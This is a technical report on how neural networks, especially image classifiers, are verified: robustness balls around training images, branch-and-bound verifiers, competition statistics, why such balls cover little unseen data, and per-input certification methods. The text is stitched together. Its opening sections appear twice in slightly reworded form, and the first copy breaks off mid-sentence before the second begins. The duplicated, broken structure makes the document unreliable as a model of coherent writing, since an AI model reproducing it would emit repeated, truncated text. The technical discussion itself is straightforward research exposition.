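# Neural activation patterns and training data as specifications for verifying neural networks

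## What is a neural network verified against?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some range, not just the tested ones. Such a proof needs a precise statement of correct behaviour, called the specification. For some networks, engineers can write the specification from what they know about the task, but nobody can fully state what makes an image a "7" or a dog. Most work on image classifiers therefore uses labelled examples as a substitute, and a 2023 proposal uses patterns of neuron activity inside the network.

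### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. Verification research usually uses the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either active or inactive on a given input, and fixing the state of every neuron reduces the network to a linear formula. A classifier outputs one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score. A classifier for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, takes 784 brightness values and produces ten scores.

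*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output adds the first two and subtracts the third, which always gives the larger of x₁ and x₂. A second network has the same shape but less tidy weights. It outputs 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it looks like a slightly noisy version of the first. Suppose its output must stay within 1 of the larger number for all inputs between 0 and 100. All three test points meet this requirement, but the input (100, 0) violates it, with an output of 107.9.

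That demand is a specification, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must satisfy everywhere in that region. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write it as a pair (Φ, Ψ) and require that Ψ(N(x)) hold for every x that satisfies Φ(x), where N is the network. The input (100, 0) is a counterexample because it lies in the region but its output violates the condition. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and looks for a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

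### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Much of the interest in verifying image classifiers comes from the discovery that even a very accurate network can change its answer when somebody alters an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to see. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) credit this discovery to Szegedy and colleagues in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. A car's vision system might miss a pedestrian for the same reason. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case alterations to the training data, helps only in part, and Cordeiro and colleagues regard the problem as unresolved.

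Local robustness is the specification that rules out adversarial examples near one chosen input. Take a reference input x with label i, and write Fᵢ for the score that the network gives to label i. The network is locally robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and every label j ≠ i: Fᵢ(x′) > Fⱼ(x′).

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the region, called the norm ball around x, contains every image that can be reached by changing each pixel independently by at most ε. Typically ε is tiny. One set of test problems for small image networks uses 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Each image there has 3,072 numbers, so even if we count only whole steps of brightness, one ball can hold up to 3³⁰⁷² different images. That is too many to test one by one, which is why a proof is needed.

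Definitions of robustness differ in where the label i comes from. Ren and colleagues use the network's own answer on x, so a network that misclassifies a certain 7 as a 1 counts as robust if it gives the same answer throughout the ball. Other definitions use the dataset's label, so a wrong answer at the centre is already a violation. In both versions, the formula constrains the network only near x.

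### How a verifier reaches its answer

A verifier run ends with a proof, a counterexample or no verdict, because time ran out or the method was too coarse to decide. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic approaches. An exact method translates the network and the specification into logical constraints for a solver. It is precise but very slow on large networks. A bounding method computes a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on the region. If the whole range satisfies the specification, so does the network. But the range is wider than the true set of outputs, because the method replaces the bend in each undecided ReLU with straight lines, and the approximation error builds up from layer to layer. When part of the range violates the specification,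 the cause may be a real fault or only this error.

Most leading verifiers now combine the two ideas in a scheme called branch and bound. The verifier first tries to prove the property by bounding the outputs. If that fails and the suspected violation is a false alarm, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Each case is easier because that neuron is now linear. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small network on two inputs between 0 and 1, where a positive margin would prove the property. Bounding the whole problem gives a margin of −2.1, and the violation is a false alarm. Splitting once gives margins of −1.8 and −2, both false alarms again. Splitting both cases gives four smaller ones. Two have a margin of 0.4 and are therefore proved, one is another false alarm at −0.3, and one at −1.4 contains a real counterexample.

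The verifier Marabou splits on neuron states in this way. Such a verifier is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches a verdict given unlimited time, because nothing remains to approximate once it has fixed every neuron's state. A list of neurons with fixed states is called an activation pattern, and here it serves only for bookkeeping. Bounding without splitting is faster but more likely to end without a verdict. A program can use both methods. α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier in recent competitions, is fast because it computes bounds on graphics processors, but it still splits when bounding is not enough.

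*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much splitting helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bounds, without splitting. It found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but produced far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). Part of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and scored on fewer sets of problems.

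Splitting can go on for a very long time. A network with K ReLU neurons allows up to 2ᴷ combinations of states. Good heuristics avoid most of them, but the difficulty remains because verification is NP-hard. This means that a verifier that was fast on every network would also give a fast method for solving a large family of puzzles for which nobody has found one. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can encode this puzzle with one input per variable, using 1 for true and 0 for false. A neuron that computes max(0, c − a − b) then outputs 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds, so the network can count failed clauses. Further neurons raise a second output above zero whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The verifier's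 task is to prove that no input satisfies all the clauses while keeping the second output at zero. Any counterexample solves the puzzle, and a proof shows that it has no solution. Edoardo Manino built one of the competition's problem sets this way, using 100 formulas whose answers he already knew, to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

The difficulty also arises outside contrived cases. For another problem set, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness queries about six image classifiers, all trained to make such proofs easier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the queries ended without a verdict, and the rate for the worst of the six networks was 14%.

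### Where engineers could write the rules

ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, needs no examples. It consists of 45 small networks, with 300 neurons each, that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. The five inputs describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, using quantities such as distance, angles and speeds. The five outputs are the possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software also formulated properties that the networks should satisfy. Under Property 3, which is typical, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The verifier receives this property as an interval for each of the five inputs and one condition on the outputs.

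Property 3 covers every encounter of its kind, even if the training data contained nothing like it, and it comes from a person's understanding of flight rather than from the network. It is also quite weak, because it forbids one of five advisories without specifying which of the other four is right. Even here, the written rules do not fully describe good advice. They list a few things that must never happen, which may well be enough for a safety engineer.

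Other networks with meaningful inputs and outputs allow similar rules. A network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid must balance power at each node and stay within each generator's limits. A network that looks up records in a database should have bounded error.

A pixel has no comparable meaning. Whether a picture shows a dog does not depend on any pixel lying in some interval, and if the dog moves slightly to the left, nearly all the values change while the right answer does not. Bollig makes the point that writing down when a picture represents a dog is extremely hard, and adds: "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore." This seems right to me as far as complete specifications go,

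## What is a neural network verified against?

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the trained network behaves correctly on every input in some range, not just the inputs that were tested. The proof needs a precise statement of correct behaviour, called the specification. For some networks, engineers can write the specification from what they know about the task, but nobody can fully state what makes an image a "7" or a dog. Most work on image classifiers therefore uses labelled examples instead, and a 2023 proposal uses patterns of neuron activity inside the network.

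### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. Verification research usually uses the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each ReLU neuron is therefore either active or inactive on a given input, and fixing the state of every neuron reduces the network to a linear formula. A classifier outputs one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score. For example, a classifier for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, takes 784 brightness values and produces ten scores.

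Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output adds the first two and subtracts the third, which always gives the larger of x₁ and x₂. A second network has the same shape but less tidy weights. It outputs 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it looks like a slightly noisy version of the first. Suppose the output must stay within 1 of the larger input whenever both inputs are between 0 and 100. The network meets this requirement at all three test points but violates it at (100, 0), where it outputs 107.9.

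That demand is a specification, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must satisfy everywhere in the region. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a pair (Φ, Ψ) and requires that Ψ(N(x)) hold for every x that satisfies Φ(x), where N is the network. The input (100, 0) is a counterexample. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and looks for a proof or a counterexample.

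### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Much of the interest in verifying image classifiers comes from the discovery that even a very accurate network can change its answer when someone alters an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to see. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) credit this discovery to Szegedy and colleagues in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples, and they might cause a car's vision system to miss a pedestrian. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case alterations to the training data, helps only partly, and Cordeiro and colleagues consider the problem unresolved.

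Local robustness is the specification that rules out adversarial examples near one chosen input. Take a reference input x with label i, and write Fᵢ for the score that the network gives to label i. The network is locally robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and every label j ≠ i: Fᵢ(x′) > Fⱼ(x′).

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the region, called the norm ball around x, contains every image made by changing each pixel independently by at most ε. A typical ε is tiny. For example, one set of test problems for small image networks uses 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Each image in that set consists of 3,072 numbers, so even counting only whole steps of brightness, one ball can hold up to 3³⁰⁷² images. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof is needed.

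Whether a network counts as robust can depend on where the label i comes from. Ren and colleagues use the network's own prediction on x, so a network that classifies a certain 7 as a 1 throughout the ball is robust by their definition. Other formulations use the label from the dataset, so misclassifying x is itself a violation. Both versions constrain the network only near x.

### How a verifier reaches its answer

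A verifier run ends with a proof, a counterexample, or no verdict if time runs out or the method is too coarse to decide. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic approaches. An exact method translates the network and the specification into logical constraints for a solver, which is precise but very slow on large networks. A bounding method computes a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on the region. If the whole range satisfies the specification, so does the network. But the range is wider than the true set of outputs, because the method replaces the bend in each undecided ReLU with straight lines, and the resulting error accumulates from layer to layer. If part of the range violates the specification, the network may have a real fault, or the range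 may just be too wide.

The leading verifiers now combine the two ideas in a method called branch and bound. The verifier first tries to bound the outputs. If that fails and the suspected violation proves spurious, it splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen neuron is active and one where it is inactive. Each case is easier because that neuron is now linear. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small network on two inputs between 0 and 1, where a positive margin would be a proof. Bounding the whole problem gives a margin of −2.1, and the suspected violation is a false alarm. Splitting once gives margins of −1.8 and −2, both with false alarms. Splitting each of those cases gives four smaller ones. Two have a margin of 0.4 and are proved, one has a margin of −0.3 and another false alarm, and one has a margin of −1.4 and contains a real counterexample.

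Marabou is a well-known verifier that splits on neuron states in this way. Such a verifier is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches a verdict given unlimited time, because nothing is left to approximate once every neuron's state is fixed. A list of neurons with fixed states is called an activation pattern, and here it serves only for bookkeeping. Bounding without splitting is faster but more often ends without a verdict. A program can combine the two methods. α,β-CROWN, which won the last two yearly competitions, gets its speed from computing bounds on graphics processors, but it still splits when necessary.

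*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much splitting helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the 1,182 found by α,β-CROWN, but it proved that none existed in only 544 cases, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer sets of problems.

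Splitting can take a very long time, since a network with K ReLU neurons allows up to 2ᴷ combinations of states. Good heuristics avoid most of them but cannot remove the difficulty, because verification is NP-hard. A verifier that was fast on every network would also give a fast method for a large family of puzzles with no known fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can encode this puzzle with one input per variable, using 1 for true and 0 for false. A neuron that computes max(0, c − a − b) then outputs 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds, so the network's first output can count the failed clauses. Further neurons make a second output positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The verifier's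 task is to prove that no input makes both outputs zero. Any counterexample solves the puzzle, and a proof shows that it has no solution. Edoardo Manino built one of the competition's problem sets this way, with 100 formulas whose answers he knew beforehand, to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

Verifiers also leave some queries about ordinary image classifiers unresolved. For another problem set, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness queries about six networks, all trained to make such proofs easier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the queries ended without a verdict, and for the worst network the figure was 14%.

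### Where engineers could write the rules

The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, specifies its properties without examples. It is a set of 45 small networks, with 300 neurons each, that advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. The five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds in an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder. The five outputs correspond to the possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software also formulated properties that the networks should satisfy. Under Property 3, which is typical, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The verifier receives this property as an interval for each of the five inputs and one condition on the outputs.

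Property 3 covers every encounter of its kind, whether or not the training data included anything like it, and it comes from somebody's understanding of flight rather than from the network. It is also quite weak, because it forbids one of five advisories and leaves open which of the other four is right. Even here, the written rules prohibit a few outcomes but do not fully describe good advice. Proof that those outcomes never happen may be all that a safety engineer wants.

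We can write similar rules for other networks with meaningful inputs and outputs. A network that plans electricity flow through a grid must balance power at each node and stay within each generator's limits. A network that looks up records in a database should have a bounded error.

A pixel has no comparable meaning. Whether a picture shows a dog does not depend on any one pixel's value lying in some interval, and moving the dog slightly to the left changes many of the values but not the right answer. Bollig calls it incredibly challenging to specify when a picture represents a dog, and adds that "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore."

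Researchers began using examples to get around this problem. Cordeiro and colleagues explain the reasoning in terms of the data manifold, meaning the inputs that a network will actually encounter in use. These are a small part of all possible inputs, most of which look like static, and there is no reason to require any particular output for static. Ideally, a specification would cover only the data manifold. Since in most cases nobody can define the manifold, the common approach approximates it by the union of small regions around the training inputs. This approach assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout each region, which is plausible when ε is one step of brightness. It also assumes that the regions include the images that the network will later receive, which is far less obvious.

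### What the yearly competition verifies

Researchers have held VNN-COMP every year since 2020 to compare verifiers. The organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost, with common file formats for networks and specifications. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none if it reaches no verdict, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

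When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce its counterexample, and the organisers run that input through the network. They have no equally simple test for a proof. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN did so only once in more than 3,000 cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples that, because of rounding, broke the specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. Calling a network "verified" therefore means that a particular program, which may have bugs, has reported a proof. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

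Neither report states what share of the problems concern local robustness, but it can be counted from the descriptions. The main track of 2026 had 24 problem sets with 3,373 instances. Seven sets, with 903 instances (27% of the total), test the plain form of local robustness for an image classifier. Four more use some other region around a single example. One surrounds a sentence with a box that contains reworded versions of it, two cover small camera movements and distortions of an image, and the last applies bounded changes to the input of an object detector. Together, these 11 sets contain 66% of the instances, although the sentence set alone contributes 1,080. The count may be slightly low, because two further sets mix robustness with other properties and one has no published description.

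By the same count, three of the 16 sets in the 2025 main track were plain robustness sets, or six under the wider definition. Much of the rise is due to the voting rules. Entrants choose which sets go into the main track, and in 2026 they promoted several older image sets from the secondary track. Most of the remaining problems are either of the ACAS Xu type, with rules about aircraft, power grids, controllers or databases, or artificial tests of the verifiers. Neither year's report describes a problem set that states, in terms of pixels, what an image of some class looks like.

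Engineers verify neural networks against rules where they have them, and verify image classifiers on balls around examples. Can labelled examples, with a ball around each, serve as the specification of an image classifier? Can regions derived from the network's own activation patterns make a better specification?

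## How much unseen data do verified balls around training points reach?

People use classifiers to label new images, so a specification made of balls around labelled examples should contain at least some of those new images. We can check this on a test set of labelled images that were not used in training. Coverage is the share of a class's test images that lie inside the specification's region. Balls of radius 0.2 around the MNIST training images have zero coverage.

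### The coverage objection

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2023) objects to specifying behaviour by balls around examples, which it calls "data as specification". Its example is an MNIST test image of a "1". Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the largest possible L∞ distance between two images is 1. The closest training image, also a "1", is 0.5294 away. But an adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 is only 0.2 away from that training image.

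A ball around the training image needs a radius of at least 0.5294 to contain the test image, and any ball of radius 0.2 or more already contains a counterexample. A faster verifier would not help, because the statement it would have to prove is false. Geng and colleagues ran the verifier Marabou on the ball of radius 0.2, once for each of the nine wrong labels. It found counterexamples for 0, 2 and 8 and ran out of time on the other six. (In the slides for their talk, Geng and colleagues centre the 0.2 ball on the test image instead. That would be a different complaint, about how fragile the network is near new images rather than about how far the training images reach.)

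One image may not be representative, so they also measured the distance between every pair of MNIST images with the same label. In each class, the smallest distance is well above 0.05, which they give as the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Their chart shows most pairs more than 0.99 apart, close to the maximum. This second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because coverage depends on the distance from a test image to its nearest training image, and two randomly chosen 4s can be far apart even if each has a close neighbour.

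*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that balls of radius 0.2 around training points contain no MNIST test images. Balls of radius 0.05 with the same centres lie inside these, so they contain none either. The paper describes 0.2 as the largest radius in the competition, which seems to conflict with the earlier paper's figure of 0.05. Both may be right, since the earlier figure is for 2021 alone and the 2024 paper doesn't specify a year.

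Geng and colleagues conclude that specifications should come from activation patterns, which in their experiments cover up to 84% of the test images of a digit. Before accepting that conclusion, we should ask why the balls cover so few unseen images. If the network is less robust than it could be, better training would allow larger balls. But similar images may also be far apart in L∞ distance, and then better training would not be enough.

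### How much a more robust network would help

To see how much robustness the data allow, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each training and test image to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance for training images and for test images, next to the radius at which researchers usually attack networks on each dataset. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs.

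| Dataset | Closest training pair with different labels | Closest test and training pair with different labels | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure for training pairs excludes three images, including a duplicate that appears under more than one label. Restricted ImageNet needed similar cleaning.

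Yang and colleagues conclude from these gaps and a simple theorem that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these datasets. Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier picks the class nearest to the input. An input within r of some "7" is at least r away from every image of every other class, so the classifier answers "7". It is therefore both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. The proof uses the distance to every possible image of a class, which nobody can compute, so it shows that a robust classifier exists but not how to train one.

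Actual networks fall well short of this. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and its test accuracy fell from 93.8% to 0% under attack at radius 0.031. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 43.5% but lowered accuracy without an attack to 83.5%. On the training images, the same adversarially trained network kept about 93% accuracy under attack. The attack therefore found no misclassified point in most balls around training images, though it may have missed some, but it found one in most balls around test images. This is a serious problem for using training images as the specification, because a network can pass nearly every check around them and still fail around most unseen images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount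 of training data.

Yang and colleagues' figures may overstate the true robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Certified training aims for proof by computing bounds on the network's outputs over a whole ball and adjusting the weights so that those bounds guarantee the correct label. Müller, Eckert and colleagues, in *Certified Training* (2023), obtained proofs for about 93% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3, with a network that classified about 99% of them correctly. On CIFAR-10 they reached about 63% at radius 2/255 and about 35% at 8/255 (the 0.031 in the table), but ordinary accuracy fell sharply, to about 79% at the smaller radius and 52% at the larger.

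On MNIST, training can fix much of the fragility in the example. The network that Geng and colleagues used had a counterexample at 0.2, while other networks are provably robust at 0.3 for most images. But a ball of radius 0.3 around the training "1" is far too small to contain the test image, which is at distance 0.5294.

Better training can enlarge the verified balls only up to a limit set by the training data. Balls around two training images with different labels must not overlap, because the network cannot give two answers at a shared point. The closest such pair on MNIST is 0.737 apart, so if all the balls have the same radius, that radius must stay below about 0.369, however good the network. On CIFAR-10 the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.106, or 27/255. This is more than three times the radius at which networks from certified training are verified on a third of the test images,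 so better training still has a lot of room to improve results on CIFAR-10.

The limit applies only if all the balls are the same size. The training "1" could have a larger ball if its neighbours had smaller ones, and Yang and colleagues' distances don't rule out a radius of 0.53 for that one image.

### Why similar images lie far apart

The images inside such a ball rule it out. Pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1, so a blank grey image with every pixel at 0.5 differs from any other image by at most 0.5 at each pixel. A ball of radius 0.5294 around a "1" therefore contains that blank image. Verifying the ball would mean proving that the network classifies the blank image as a "1", which we should not want to be true.

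Within a radius of r, an alteration can raise the black background to r and lower the white stroke to 1 − r, which leaves a contrast of 1 − 2r. At 0.3 the digit keeps 40% of its contrast and is easy to read. At 0.369 it keeps about 26%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. The specification assumes that the right label stays the same throughout the ball, which is at least plausible on MNIST up to a radius of 0.5 but false beyond it.

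This test image lies outside every ball worth verifying because of the metric, and improving the network would not change that. L∞ distance measures only the largest change in any single pixel. If a person writes the same "1" slightly further to the right, some pixel that was black becomes white, and the distance jumps to nearly 1 even though both pictures show the same digit. Adding 0.2 of noise to all 784 pixels produces a much smaller distance. L∞ is therefore a poor way to find images with the same content, though it is a sensible way to limit an attacker who should not be able to alter any pixel much.

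Geng and colleagues found the same problem with L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes and so takes every pixel into account. Same-class distances in L2 were again much larger than the radii that verifiers can prove. This result does not show how other metrics would do, such as one that allows for shifts and rotations.

The distances contain useful information about labels, even in L∞. The test image in the example lies 0.5294 from a training "1", while Yang and colleagues found that every training image of another class is at least 0.812 away. Copying the label of the nearest training image would therefore classify this one correctly. But even similar images are far apart, and a specification made of separate balls cannot use the fact that dissimilar ones are further apart.

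### Balls around samples of a surface

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a more general reason why balls around training points reach so little unseen data. It models the images of a class as a surface of low dimension k in the d-dimensional space of all possible pixel values. For MNIST, d is 784, while k would count the ways a digit can vary, such as its slant or stroke thickness. The points within ε of the surface form a tube around it. A classifier must be right throughout this tube to resist changes of size up to ε to every image of the class, including images outside the training set.

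Balls of radius ε around n training images fill part of the tube. In L2 distance, the share that they fill is at most

n · π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · ε^k / V,

where V is the size of the surface (its length if k is 1, its area if k is 2) and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The proof compares two volumes. The balls together cannot exceed n times the volume of one ball. The tube has at least the volume that we get by attaching a (d − k)-dimensional ball of radius ε at right angles to every point of the surface. This holds as long as ε is small enough that the tube does not run into itself. If n and k stay fixed while d grows, the bound shrinks to zero.

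If the sample points lie on a square grid just fine enough for the balls to cover a flat two-dimensional sheet, the radius and area cancel out and the bound becomes π/d. In 784 dimensions, the balls therefore fill at most 0.4% of the tube around the sheet, even though they contain every point of the sheet itself. For a flat ten-dimensional surface with the same kind of grid, the bound is about three parts in a billion.

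This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies close to its outer edge. With d at 784 and k at 2, more than 99.9% of the tube is at least 0.99ε away from the sheet. A ball centred on the sheet extends that far out only within about 0.14ε of its centre, measured along the sheet, so it misses nearly all of the tube's volume beyond that distance. More samples could fill the gaps, but the number required grows with d as well as k, whereas the number required to cover the sheet itself depends only on k.

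*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) applies the theorem to training. An adversary that searches for worst-case perturbations only inside the balls misses most of the tube, where the network can behave arbitrarily.

Test images should lie on or near the surface rather than at the edge of the tube, and the surface is easier to cover, so the theorem does not explain the zero on MNIST. But covering the surface may still take an enormous number of samples. If a class formed a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, covering it with a grid of balls of radius 0.2 would take roughly 950 million points, while MNIST has 60,000 training images for all ten digits together. Nobody knows whether digits form anything like such a cube, so this example gives only a sense of scale.

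The result also depends on the norm. In L∞ the balls are cubes, and if a flat sheet runs parallel to the pixel axes, cubes that cover the sheet fill the entire tube. Real images presumably do not align with the axes so neatly, but extending the result from L2 to L∞, the norm verifiers mostly use, needs a separate argument.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem comes from relying on balls, not just from a shortage of data. Their two classes are parallel k-dimensional sheets, two units apart. One method guarantees the right label only within distance 1 of each sample, the largest radius the gap allows. The other copies the label of the nearest sample. To be right throughout the tubes around the sheets, the ball method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many samples as the nearest-neighbour method, or 32 times as many for k = 10. Nearest-neighbour labelling needs fewer because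 the region closest to each sample extends outwards from the sheet into places the ball does not reach.

A network can still classify images correctly outside the verified balls, but the balls give no proof that it does. Yang and colleagues' ordinary MNIST networks classify more than 99% of the test images correctly, even though no test image lies within 0.2 of a training image.

### Between the training images instead of near them

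New images might lie among the training images without being close to any single one. One way to make this idea precise is to use the convex hull of the training set, the set of all weighted averages of its images. The hull is far larger than the union of the balls, and if new images usually fell inside it, we might at least say that the network was interpolating between training images.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that interpolation, where a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points, almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the existing ones only if their number grows roughly like 2^(d/2), which is about 10^118 for 784 dimensions. Real images are not spread evenly, but the paper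 reports the same pattern on standard image datasets.

A single pixel can put an image outside the hull. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, it is black in every weighted average of them, so a test image with a grey speck in that corner lies outside the hull, even though the speck doesn't affect which digit the image shows. Conversely, the average of a "1" and a "7" lies inside the hull but may have no correct label. Whether an image lies inside the hull is therefore weak evidence about whether a network should classify it correctly.

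Bonnasse-Gahot replied along these lines in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022). He used a second network to compress the activity of the last hidden layer to a few dimensions, and in that compressed space most test images did fall inside the hull of the training images. Other measures of closeness to the training set predicted accuracy better than membership of the hull. The result about pixel space still holds, but it matters much less in light of this reply. The reply also gives some reason to look for a specification in the network's internal activity, although no one has verified a hull in such a compressed space.

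### Certifying each input as it arrives

Supporters of norm balls can answer that balls were never meant to cover unseen data. An engineer worried about tampering wants to know how well a network resists small changes, and can estimate that from a sample of images without covering the rest. Geng and colleagues grant in the follow-up that balls are "a fair and effective testbed" for robustness. I think this answer is right about robustness, and it makes the zero on MNIST less damning than it first sounds.

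It also suggests a way around the coverage problem. When a new image arrives, a program can try to certify a ball centred on that image instead of on a training image. A complete verifier is usually too slow for this, since some queries run for 1,000 seconds without a verdict, but there are two faster approaches.

One way to verify a ball is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. Suppose each score has this property and the highest score leads the next by m. Moving the input by t can lower the highest score by at most Lt and raise any other by at most Lt, so the answer cannot change while t is below m/(2L). With L = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the certified radius is 0.2. If L is known, computing the radius takes only one run of the network, to find m. *Intriguing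 Properties of Robust Classification* mostly uses networks with L = 1 for this reason, and treats the share of images that pass as a conservative estimate of the true robust accuracy. Such networks are hard to train well. Yang and colleagues noted in 2020 that a strict limit on L across all inputs still made networks less expressive.

Randomised smoothing needs no special architecture. In the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), a program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability p above one half, it stays the same everywhere inside the L2 ball of radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) around the image, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The method works on very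 large networks because it only needs to run them.

The guarantee, however, applies to the vote, not the original network, and it holds only with high statistical confidence because the program estimates p from a sample. The radius is also much smaller in L∞, the norm used elsewhere in this report. Changing all 784 pixels by the same amount produces an L2 length 28 times that amount, so an L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees only about 0.04 in L∞.

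Neither approach can prove that the label at the centre is right. If a network misreads a 7 as a 1 by a wide margin, the program will certify a large ball around the mistake. A training image at least comes with a label from a person to compare with the network's answer, but a new image does not. Centring the balls on new inputs therefore solves the coverage problem but gives up the human label, which was the only part of the specification that came from outside the network.

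A labelled test set provides some of this information as a statistic. If 93% of test images are both correctly classified and certified, we can expect a similar share of future images to be, provided they resemble the test set. This estimate is useful, but it does not identify which images will be misclassified or uncertified.

We can sometimes do better by combining the two kinds of ball. If a network has a certified radius of 0.3 around both the training "1" of the earlier example and the test image 0.5294 away, the two balls overlap, since the midpoint between the images is about 0.265 from each. The network gives one answer throughout each ball, so it must give the same answer on both images, and we can trace the new image's label back to one that a person assigned. On MNIST, such a link of up to 0.6 would never join a test image to a training image with a different label, because the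 closest such pair is 0.812 apart. The share of test images with a training image within 0.6 would be easy to compute and would show how much of the lost coverage this recovers.

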